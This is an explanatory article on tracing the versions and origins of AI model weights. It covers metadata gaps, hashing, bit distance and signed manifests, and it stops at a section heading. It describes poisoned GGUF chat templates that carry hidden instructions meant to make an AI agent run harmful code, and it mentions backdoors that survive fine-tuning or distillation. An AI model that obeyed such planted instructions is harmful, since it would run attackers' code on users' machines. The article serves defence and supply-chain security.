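# Identifying the versions and origins of AI model weights in shared repositories

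## What counts as the same model, and why repository labels fail

Identifying the weights of an AI model means working out which model a set of files contains and which earlier model it came from. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and publish the result under a new name, and many people do. The largest place to publish them is the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, which is a page with its files. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public model records on the Hub in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Uploaders added 100,576 of them in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025.

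An uploader may name the model theirs was derived from on its Hub page, but the Hub does not require or check this. Someone who needs to identify a model may have to examine the file itself, the weights in it, the model's behavior, or a mark the developer embedded before release.

### What a model repository holds

Weights take up most of the space in a repository. They are stored as tensors, which are rectangular arrays of numbers. Each tensor has a name, a shape and a number type. A language model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 15 gigabytes. The other files are much smaller. The configuration, usually a file named config.json, gives the architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The chat template is a pattern for turning a conversation into one string, with markers to show where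 each speaker starts. The model card is a text page for human readers that begins with a block of machine-readable fields. One of those fields, `base_model`, is for the parent model's name.

Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. For example, if a publisher corrects the chat template, the model may answer differently even though its weights have not changed.

A safetensors file opens with a header in JSON, a plain-text notation for data, that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor. The numbers themselves follow the header. Large models come in several such files, called shards. The Hub lets a program request any range of bytes, so the tool described in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads the headers first and then fetches only the parts of the weights it needs.

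GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file normally holds the weights, the architecture settings and the tokenizer, and it usually stores each weight in fewer bits than the original. One GGUF version of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, takes 4.4 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the standard converter also reorders some rows of the attention tensors in Llama-type models, so a number-by-number comparison with the original fails until someone restores their order.

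### How one model becomes many

The simplest way to make a new repository is to download a popular model and upload it again unchanged. People also alter the weights in several ways.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model, usually on much less data than its first training, and shifts the weights slightly. A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original tensor $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices whose product gets added to it:

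$$W' = W + BA$$

Many uploaders publish only an adapter, which is a small addition to a parent model's weights, stored as thin matrices. For a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, matrices of rank 16 hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full tensor. A repository that holds only an adapter doesn't contain a complete model, and the adapter is close to useless without the name of its parent.

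*Quantization* rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. In a simple scheme, a block of neighbouring weights shares one scale $s$, and the file stores each weight $w$ as the whole number nearest to $w/s$. With $s = 0.01$, a weight of 0.0537 is stored as 5, and a program that loads the file converts the 5 back to 0.05. Nearly every stored number has changed, but the model still behaves much as before.

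*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape. The simplest merge is a weighted average, tensor by tensor: $W = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2$. *Pruning* removes weights that seem to contribute little. It can set them to zero, which keeps every tensor's shape, or cut out whole rows or layers, which changes the model's shape.

*Distillation* differs from all of these because it trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying any of the teacher's weights.

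People also apply these steps one after another. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, drew the documented part of the Hub as a graph, with an arrow from each parent to its children. Among more than 314,000 models, over 96% of the vision models were one step from an original model. Only 55% of the language models were, and more than 5% of them were at least five steps away. When a label names only the immediate parent of such a model, a reader can trace the model to its origin only if every earlier uploader in the chain also filled in the field.

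### Four questions in place of one

"Is this the same model?" is too loose to answer. It covers four questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. *Are these the same bytes?* An untouched re-upload passes. A file with one altered character in its header fails, even if every weight is intact.
2. *Are these the same weights in another form?* The publisher may have converted the file from safetensors to GGUF, renamed the tensors, split the shards differently or quantized the numbers.
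3. *Is this a derivative of a known model?* A derivative is a model whose weights someone made by changing those of another, the base model. Fine-tunes, merges and pruned models all belong here.
4. *Who published it?* This is a fact about an account or an organisation, and the weights alone cannot settle it.

The company that publishes a model often didn't train the weights it started from. NVIDIA publishes a family of language models under the name Nemotron. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, used release documents to sort 46 of them by their starting weights. Twenty-seven began as Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, nine as Llama models from Meta, and only ten from weights that NVIDIA had trained itself. A buyer who assumed from the NVIDIA label that NVIDIA had trained the starting weights would be wrong about 36 of the 46.

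### What the labels cover

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of models with a `base_model` tag. Of the 1,922,385 models listed on the Hub on 8 August 2025, 568,496 (29.6%) had the tag, and only 7.1% named a training dataset.

Bin Adil and Aamir repeat a different figure, that over 60% of models have no documented parent, and credit it to the Model Atlas work of Horwitz and colleagues. The original findings were slightly different. In March 2025, when the Hub held about 1.5 million models, Horwitz and colleagues found that approximately 60% had no documentation of any kind. They separately put the unknown part of their graph at over 60%, mainly because uploaders leave out the parent. They also counted about 400,000 labelled links between parent and child. Each labelled child needs at least one link, so at most 27%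 of the models had a named parent. The share without one was therefore 70% or more on both 2025 counts, and "over 60%" is, if anything, too low.

A model trained from scratch has no parent to name, so its field is correctly blank, and these counts cannot distinguish such models from derivatives whose makers left the field empty. Many of the blanks do seem to be omissions. MobileNet, a small vision model, had over 70 million downloads a month but only five documented fine-tunes, which is unlikely to be a complete list.

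The gaps extend beyond abandoned experiments to models that people download. For each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, Erfan and colleagues used a tool to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what the model consists of. About 73% of the inventories listed a licence and 39% listed a dataset. On average, they earned a fifth of the marks available for model-card information. A field earns marks for being filled in, whether or not the entry is true.

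*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a map of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or incorrect. The figure does not separate missing fields from incorrect ones, which are much harder to detect and therefore to count.

Labels also break when a publisher deletes the repository they point to. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 original models in their graph and found that 1,612 were gone. One was a widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its removal left 3,038 broken references.

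Configuration files are more reliably available than model cards because software needs them to load the model, so uploaders rarely leave them out. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combines config.json with whatever tags exist to fill in missing metadata. This works well enough for learning what kind of model a file contains, but not for establishing its ancestry, because anyone can edit a configuration, and even an accurate one shows only a shared design. OpenLLaMA has tensors of the same shapes as Meta's Llama, yet its developers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir include OpenLLaMA in their reference database, the set of known models against which they compare an unknown one, to catch methods that mistake it for Llama.

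### When the label is wrong

A wrong label is worse than a blank one because it misleads people. Bin Adil and Aamir recount three disputes in which a published account of a model's origin was challenged. In June 2024, Llama3-V was found to have copied substantially from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September 2024, the promoters of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but their claims did not hold up when volunteers compared its weights with those of other models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a statistic of the attention layers in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same statistic in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and the repository with the analysis went offline.

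In each case, the check depended on someone with the right skills and spare time. This was a problem in the Pangu dispute, where the press reported the number worldwide but no neutral party was in a position to rerun the analysis.

### Does a distilled model descend from its teacher?

Even with perfect records, people would disagree about some entries in the family tree because they can define *provenance* differently. In its plain sense, the word means the history of how a model's weights were derived. Cisco, the network equipment company, has published rules for provenance called the Model Provenance Constitution, which Chang and colleagues adopt. Under those rules, two models are linked if they are identical, or if one is a mechanical transformation of the other, a formal distillation of it, or a direct descendant of one of its checkpoints (saved states of the weights). A chain of such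 steps also counts. Models are not linked merely because they share an architecture, tokenizer, training set or family name, or because they behave similarly.

Distillation fits awkwardly in that list because it copies no weights. But under the Constitution, training on synthetic data, meaning text or labels that another model produced, does not create a link by itself. A student trained to match its teacher's outputs is therefore linked, while a model trained on documents the same teacher wrote presumably is not. The difference seems small, since both models learned from the same source, and it may take the developer's records to tell which kind of training happened.

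In the rival approach, the only criterion is whether weights were copied. The Pangu analysis treats a model as either derived from another through continued training or trained independently. A student model that starts from its own random weights therefore counts as independent, however much it learned from its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir draw the same line and declare distillation out of scope because comparing weights cannot detect it.

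The narrower test is easier to apply because its evidence is in the files, while the wider one relies on documentation. For any link, the Constitution requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoint, or authoritative analysis by a third party. It does not accept statistical similarity alone. A comparison of weights that finds no match is evidence against copying but does not rule out distillation. Under the four questions, a distilled student is not a derivative, however one classifies its provenance.

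### Who needs the answer

The better definition depends on who is using it. A licensor mostly cares about copied weights. Some AI model licences, such as the Llama Community License, place conditions on derivatives as well as on the original, and a licensor can enforce those conditions only on the derivatives it can find.

Users face the same problem. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive software licences. These licences let anyone reuse the work as long as they include the licence text and copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. A careful user would look for it in the parent model's repository, but would first need to know which model is the parent.

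The wider definition is more useful for *incident responders*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and others in which specially built ones passed from teacher to student through distillation. Because the experimenters created these backdoors on purpose, the results do not show that every flaw can be inherited, but a responder who traces only copied weights could miss an affected student model. The developer also cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, but nobody can reliably stop the use of existing copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over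 3 million downloads a month.

*Researchers who track unsafe variants* perhaps have the hardest task, since the uploaders they follow have the least reason to label models honestly. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they name modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The original model's download count is a poor guide to how far such variants have spread. Horwitz and colleagues found that, in the documented part of the Hub, half of all models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. Counting variants by their `base_model` tags misses every variant whose uploader left the field empty.

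## Finding exact and near-exact copies by hashing

Even if the `base_model` field is empty, anyone can identify an unchanged copy by comparing the bytes. Comparing two 15-gigabyte files directly requires having both in one place, so people compare hashes instead. A hash is a short value that a program computes from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. Two people in different places can check that they have the same model file by comparing 64 characters.

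### What SHA-256 does to a file

The Hub and Ollama both identify large model files by their SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 takes a string of bytes of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The input does not include the file's name or upload date, so renaming a file does not change its hash.

The function first pads the data to a multiple of 64 bytes and cuts it into blocks $m_1, \dots, m_k$ of that size. It then starts from a fixed 256-bit value $h_0$ and works through the blocks in order:

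$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

The compression function $f$ mixes one block into the running value and returns a new 256-bit value. The last value, $h_k$, is the hash. Hashing a 14-gigabyte file takes about 219 million of these steps.

Each application of $f$ runs 64 rounds of mixing, after which every bit of the result depends on every bit of the input. Changing one bit of a block therefore changes the running value throughout, and the difference carries into every later step. On average, half of the 256 output bits change. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual encoding of text, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Two hashes are therefore either equal or unrelated, so how much they differ does not indicate how much the files differ.

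If hash outputs behave like random numbers, the chance that two different files have the same hash is $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted 5,688,779 files in the Hub's model repositories. These files form about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, so the chance of even one accidental match is about $10^{-64}$, far lower than the chance of a hardware fault in the computer doing the comparison.

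Someone could also try to create two different files with the same hash. Cryptographers design these functions to make that hard, a property called collision resistance. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256, so in practice two files with the same SHA-256 value contain the same bytes.

### Files, chunks, tensors and canonical forms

Hashing pieces smaller than a whole file allows the unchanged parts of two files to match, even after someone has edited the rest.

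*Chunk hashing* cuts a file into pieces without interpreting their contents. Content-defined chunking slides a small window along the file, computes a quick hash of the bytes inside it and cuts wherever the hash meets a set condition. The boundaries depend only on nearby bytes, so an insertion changes only the chunks around it. If the file were cut at fixed intervals, one inserted byte would shift every later boundary. Hugging Face uses content-defined chunking to avoid storing the same data twice.

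*Tensor hashing* hashes each tensor in a file separately, using the positions listed in the file's header. The hash should cover the tensor's shape as well as its bytes, since a 2-by-8 tensor and a 4-by-4 tensor can hold identical bytes. If the hash leaves out the name, a renamed tensor still matches.

A *canonical form* is an agreed way of writing out a model's tensors that removes superficial differences before hashing. One possible recipe is to convert every number to 32 bits, hash each tensor with its shape, sort the resulting hashes and hash the sorted list. Sorting removes the effect of tensor names, tensor order and the division into shards. Converting to 32 bits allows a 16-bit model to match a copy saved in 32 bits, because every value in the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, has an exact 32-bit equivalent. Rounding a 32-bit model to 16 bits loses digits, so the rounded copy's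 canonical hash no longer matches the original's.

Every rule in such a recipe is a decision about what counts as the same model, so two people get the same hash only if they chose the same rules. A recipe for matching GGUF files with their originals would also have to undo the row reordering that Bin Adil and Aamir describe.

The table below follows from these definitions, assuming that tensor hashes cover values and shape but not names, and that the canonical form is the one just described.

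| Change to the model | Whole file | Chunks | Single tensors | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File or repository renamed | Match | All match | All match | Match |
| Tensors renamed | No match | Nearly all match | All match | Match |
| Re-split into different shards | No match | Nearly all match | All match | Match |
| Metadata edited | No match | Nearly all match | All match | Match |
| 16-bit numbers widened to 32 bits | No match | Few or none match | Few or none match | Match |
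| 32-bit numbers rounded to 16 bits | No match | Few or none match | Few or none match | No match |
| Quantized | No match | Few or none match | Few or none match | No match |
| Light fine-tuning of all layers | No match | Few or none match | Few or none match | No match |
| Light fine-tuning with some layers frozen | No match | Frozen parts match | Frozen tensors match | No match |

Exact hashing can link a fine-tuned model to its parent only when the trainer froze some layers, meaning their weights were held fixed during training. The matching tensors then also show which parts the trainer froze.

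### How much of the Hub repeats exactly

*ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to save storage. It finds and removes repeated files and tensors, then compresses what remains. Wang and colleagues called the earlier 2025 version zLLM.

Wang and colleagues found that 1,182,818 of the 5.69 million files on the Hub (about 21%) were exact duplicates. Roughly a third of all repositories contained at least one. Many came from users who had re-uploaded a popular model unchanged. Duplicates made up only 8.2% of the stored bytes because they averaged about 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 2.1 for all files. A duplicate file is not always a duplicate model, since some of the duplicates were presumably shared tokenizers and configuration files.

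They then compared four piece sizes on a sample of 1,742 repositories from five language model families. The last column shows how long a 14-gigabyte model would take at the speeds they measured.

| Piece hashed | Average size | Distinct pieces | Data removed | Speed | Time for 14 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 3,717 MB | 5,683 | 3.8% | 6,503 MB/s | 2 seconds |
| Layer | 306 MB | 63,878 | 7.5% | 1,290 MB/s | 11 seconds |
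| Tensor | 41.6 MB | 452,109 | 11.1% | 1,350 MB/s | 10 seconds |
| Chunk | 0.085 MB | 221,818,920 | 12.1% | 52 MB/s | 4.5 minutes |

Tensor hashing found almost as much repetition as chunk hashing and was about 26 times as fast. Wang and colleagues project that indexing the 45 petabytes Hugging Face stored in 2025 would take about 61 gigabytes of records for tensors, compared with 30 terabytes for chunks. They examined the repeated chunks by hand and found that most were pieces of repeated tensors.

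Chunk hashing works better on the embedding tensor, which holds one row of numbers for each piece of text in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Fine-tuners sometimes add entries to the vocabulary, which changes the hash of the whole tensor, but many chunks of the old rows still match.

Even the best of these methods removed only an eighth of the data, although the same researchers found that over 99% of language models on the Hub are fine-tunes. Most fine-tuning evidently leaves few tensors unchanged, so exact hashing works well for finding re-uploads but poorly for finding derivatives.

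Quantized files are a partial exception when compared with each other. Wang and colleagues tested a 191-gigabyte repository of GGUF versions of one model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and tensor hashing reduced it to 93 gigabytes, probably because different quantization settings treat some tensors the same way. Someone with an unlabelled GGUF file could therefore match some of its tensors to a known GGUF version of the same model, even if no version in the reference database used the same settings.

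### What it costs to check a model each time it loads

A user who wants to notice tampering on their own disk has to hash the model repeatedly, ideally before every use. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured what this takes. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, occupied 8,623 megabytes in their tests, and hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds depending on the algorithm. That is a rate of about 0.33 gigabytes per second. For seven billion 16-bit weights, or 14 gigabytes, the slowest case would take

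$$\frac{14}{8.623} \times 26 \approx 42 \text{ seconds.}$$

SHA-256 should be faster than this, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Each step still depends on the result of the previous one, so multiple cores cannot share the work of hashing a single file.

Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system, uses a Merkle tree to avoid this problem. It cuts the data into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each one independently, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left. A GPU can work on thousands of blocks at once. On GPT2-XL, the GPU was 269 times as fast as the CPU for SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. For SHA-256, where the CPU was already quick, the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast. If the 26-second figure was for SHA-3, Sentry would need about a tenth of a second for GPT2-XL and less than a fifth of a second for the 14-gigabyte model.

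The value at the top of a Merkle tree differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, even when the tree uses SHA-256 at every step, so nobody can check it against the hash on a Hub page. The publisher has to compute and release the tree's value too.

Sentry can also hash each layer separately, which would let an auditor confirm that a fine-tuner changed only the layers they claimed to change. This usually takes longer than computing a single hash for the whole model, especially for models with many small tensors. ResNet152, an image model with 60 million weights in 932 tensors, took longer to hash layer by layer than VGG19, which has more than twice as many weights but only 38 tensors.

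### Pinning one version

The files behind a model's name on the Hub can change. Each repository uses Git, a version-control system for source code, and every upload creates a commit, a snapshot of all the files. The name `main` points to the newest commit. A program that loads a model by its repository name gets whatever `main` points to that day, so users may not notice when the owner replaces the files.

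Each commit has a 40-digit identifier, which Git computes from the contents of the snapshot and its history. Users can pin a download to a commit by putting its identifier in their download program's `revision` setting. The program then fetches the same files every time, or stops with an error if they are gone. For large files, the Hub also stores a SHA-256 hash and displays it on the file's page. A user who recorded the old hash can compare it with the current one to detect a replacement without downloading anything.

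Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, advises teams to record both the commit identifier and the SHA-256 hash, share exactly the file they checked, and examine each new version again. The commit identifier covers every file in the repository, including small ones such as a separate chat template, but it is useful only on the Hub. The SHA-256 hash covers one file and can be used to check a copy wherever it is found.

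Both are only as trustworthy as their source. Someone who takes over a publisher's account can upload a new file, and the page will then display the new file's hash. To detect the change, a user needs a record from before the takeover or a hash digitally signed by the publisher.

### The GGUF files of November 2026

An attack in November 2026 shows how much the choice of bytes to hash matters. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on 26 November and found five with malicious GGUF files. These five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. Equating downloads with "victims", as the title does, is an overstatement because one person can download a file several times, as Düzgün notes, and many downloaders may never have run it.

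The attackers used two parts of the file that are not weights. A GGUF file starts with a header, a table of metadata and a table of tensors, followed by the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the byte ranges that these tables list. An account called Mir2k had appended a malicious program after the last tensor, outside these ranges, so the models loaded and ran normally. The second part was the chat template, which GGUF keeps in the metadata. The altered templates added hidden instructions to the conversation, meant to lead the user, or an AI agent with access to the user's computer, to run harmful code.

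Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. A user who had recorded a file's SHA-256 hash on the 24th would have seen a different value on the 26th, because the template is inside the file. Hashes of the tensors alone would not have changed. Sentry's hash would not have changed either, because it covers the weights in the graphics processor's memory, not the file.

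The appended program is harder to catch by comparing hashes, because it was there from the first upload. The file hashed on 24 November already contained it, so a user who pinned that day's commit would have pinned the malicious program along with the model. As Cornelißen points out, a file with a matching hash is unchanged but may still be harmful. Comparing hashes exposes an addition only if one has a hash of the clean file, and there may never have been a clean version of a GGUF file that the attacker made.

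Checking the file's structure works better here. The header and tensor table determine where the last tensor ends, and any bytes beyond that point are suspect. Düzgün released a tool, GGUF Radar, that looks for such bytes and for suspicious templates without running the model. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights, which has a new file hash but should have the same tensor hashes as the infected file. Tensor hashes cover only the weights, so they did not reveal the attack, but a user can compare them to confirm that the tool left the weights unchanged.

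The safetensors format prevents an attacker from appending a program to the weights, because its loader rejects any file whose tensors do not fill the space exactly. But the chat template of a safetensors model is stored in a separate file, so a user who hashes only the weight files will miss a change to the template. Reading the template on the repository's page is not a safe substitute for hashing its file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, warns that an attacker can make the page display a clean template while the file contains a different one.

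Hiding data in the weights themselves would change the tensor hashes, so anyone with the original model's hashes could tell which tensors no longer matched. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 laboratory demonstration that wrote malware into the lowest bits of the weights.

File hashes helped find further copies. The second account, timdedid, had published three repositories under different names. The models in them were identical byte for byte, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), so one hash was enough to identify all three. Cornelißen found another copy on Ollama's site, under yet another name. He requested its manifest, a list of the release's files with the hash of each, without downloading the model. The model file's SHA-256 value matched one in Düzgün's report. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories,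 but the Ollama copy was still available and its page showed 173 downloads.

### Counting the bits that differ

Had timdedid fine-tuned each copy even slightly, the file hashes would have had nothing in common. To recognize a model after a small change, one needs a measure that also changes by a small amount. Wang and colleagues propose *bit distance*, the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights:

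$$D(w, \hat{w}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i, \hat{w}_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ are the weights at position $i$ in the two models, $n$ is the number of weights, and $H$ is the number of positions where their stored bits differ.

Most large language models on the Hub use BF16, a format that spends its 16 bits on one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the rough size of the number, and seven mantissa bits for its finer digits. Take two tiny models with four weights each:

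| First model | Second model | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0078125 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.515625 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.99609375 | 8 |

The bit distance is $(0+1+1+8)/4 = 2.5$. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which depends on how numbers are encoded and only loosely on how far apart they are. The change from 1.0 to 0.99609375 is the smallest possible step downward in BF16, but it crosses a power of two, which flips one exponent bit and all seven mantissa bits. Changing 1.0 to −1.0, a much larger change, would flip only the sign bit.

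Over billions of weights, these oddities partly average out. Wang and colleagues found that most of the bits that differed between a base model and its fine-tunes were low mantissa bits, and that the sign almost never flipped. Between unrelated models, the differences were spread almost evenly over the 16 bit positions, except that one or two exponent bits agreed more often. This is what one would expect if the sign and mantissa bits matched only by chance, which alone would add four bits to the distance.

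A test of 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families calculated the distance between pairs of models and linked each pair that fell below a fixed threshold. The models formed dense groups by family, with few links between groups. With a threshold of 4, the method correctly identified whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time.

The threshold of 4 is a compromise. Wang and colleagues simulated fine-tuning by adding random changes to random weights, and got expected distances between 3.5 and 6 for models of one family. The true minimum must be lower than 3.5, because a model that training barely changes has a distance close to zero. Unrelated families were more than 6 apart, but a threshold of 6 would merge Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are only about 4 apart. A threshold of 4 helps to keep them separate, but it will reject heavily fine-tuned models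 whose distance from their own base is 5.

Picking the wrong base model matters little for saving storage, because the file compresses less well but no data is lost. An accusation of copying needs stronger evidence than the 93.5% accuracy figure, which combines two kinds of error. Calling unrelated models related could ruin a developer's reputation, while missing a real derivative only leaves the question open. One would need the false positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs that the method calls related, preferably measured on models as hard to tell apart as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

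Bit distance also requires much more data than a hash, because it needs the actual weights of both models, while a hash of the known model is enough to recognize an exact copy. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by first discarding every candidate whose tensors have different shapes, which in practice often leaves fewer than five.

The two models must also have the same number format, with every weight in the same position. Some safetensors files list their tensors alphabetically and others don't, so a program that compares them from start to finish can match up the wrong tensors. Matching tensors by name fixes this unless someone has renamed them. Quantization is a bigger obstacle. A program can convert a quantized GGUF file back to BF16 and restore the order of its rows, but the rounding has already altered the low bits, so the copy may appear only distantly related to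 the original. Rounding has less effect on measures such as cosine similarity, which compare the weights' values instead of their stored bits.

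## Signed manifests and the problem of converted files

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but a user also needs to know that the hash came from the model's publisher. A digital signature lets the user check this. The publisher computes the signature from the data and a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

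### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's signing program hashes every file in the release, including the configuration and tokenizer.
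2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in a separate file, often called `model.sig`. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files again and compares each result with the manifest.

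Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on Granite 3.2, a small IBM language model. Deleting `config.json` from the signed folder makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact. Replacing a chat template stored in its own file would also make it fail.

Signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine the tokenizer from one release with the weights from another and every signature would still be valid. With a single manifest, a user can still check only some of the files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this for repositories that offer the same model in several formats, since most users load only one.

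### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher who keeps one private key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by creating a new key for each signature and linking it to an ordinary online account. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process, known as keyless signing:

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, which confirms that they control the account.
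3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account for a short time.
4. The program signs the manifest. It never writes the private key to disk.
5. The program stores the signature and certificate in a public log, which adds the time. Nobody can change or remove an entry later.

The certificate soon expires, but the log entry shows that the publisher signed while it was valid, so users can still check the signature years later. They have to tell the verification program which account they expect to have signed. IBM's *Signature verification* lists the account for its Granite models as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the provider as IBM's own login service.

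Someone who takes over a publisher's account can sign models in the publisher's name. The publisher can detect this by searching the log for signatures they did not make. Sigstore leaves that monitoring to its users, so an unauthorized signature may go unnoticed.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular signer signed these exact bytes, but not that the model is safe or that its model card is accurate. The card is just another file in the manifest, and a publisher can sign it even if it is false.

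Signatures can cover more than files. The Coalition for Secure AI also describes signed claims about how someone made a model or what it scored on a benchmark. The signature shows who made the claim, and the user has to decide whether to believe the signer. If a claim turns out to be false, the Coalition proposes trusting that signer less in future.

A signature on the files also doesn't show what the weights were derived from. Sigstore's documents use "provenance" to mean only that the expected creator published a file and nobody has altered it since. NVIDIA could validly sign any of the 36 Nemotron models that began as Qwen or Llama weights, and the signature would not identify the original model.

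An old signature also stays valid. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage could replace a model with an earlier version, perhaps one with a known flaw, or with a different model from the same signer. Either would pass a check of the files and the signer's identity. Kliukovkin therefore proposes also comparing the signed model name, and the version if there is one, with what the user asked for.

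### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its repository was openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The imitator had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

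The fake reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script.

A user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake if OpenAI had signed the real model and the user knew which account to expect. Copying a genuine signature file into the fake repository would not have helped the attacker, because a full check compares the whole folder with the manifest, and OpenAI's manifest would not have listed the malicious script.

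Checking only that a valid signature exists would not have caught the attack, because the attacker could have logged in to Sigstore with any account and signed the entire repository, including the script. Even checking the signer's name takes some care, because "Open-OSS" looks plausible to someone who doesn't know that OpenAI publishes under "openai".

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers in signing its models. Since March 2025, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC model catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. To check the files, users download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the verification program.

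Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried signing models automatically when users upload them. Each signature names the uploader's Kaggle account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls this an integration in one place and a prototype experiment in another, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle signs models routinely.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, presents integration with Hugging Face as a goal. Publishers can already upload a signature file to a Hub repository like any other file. IBM has released signatures for Granite models, but it labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

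A signature is useful only if someone checks it, and serving software may not. KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines, downloads a model from ordinary storage and starts it without verifying it. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed checking signatures during the download step, and the project was still reviewing his design when he wrote. He found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed should not be an obstacle. The strict mode in his design also refuses to start a model whose signature is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise delete the signature to avoid the check.

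Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a separate tool that operators can add to a cluster to verify models. The tool blocks a program from starting if the program's model fails verification, but it checks only programs that the operator has labelled. Sigstore classes it as alpha software.

### Why the original signature does not cover a converted file

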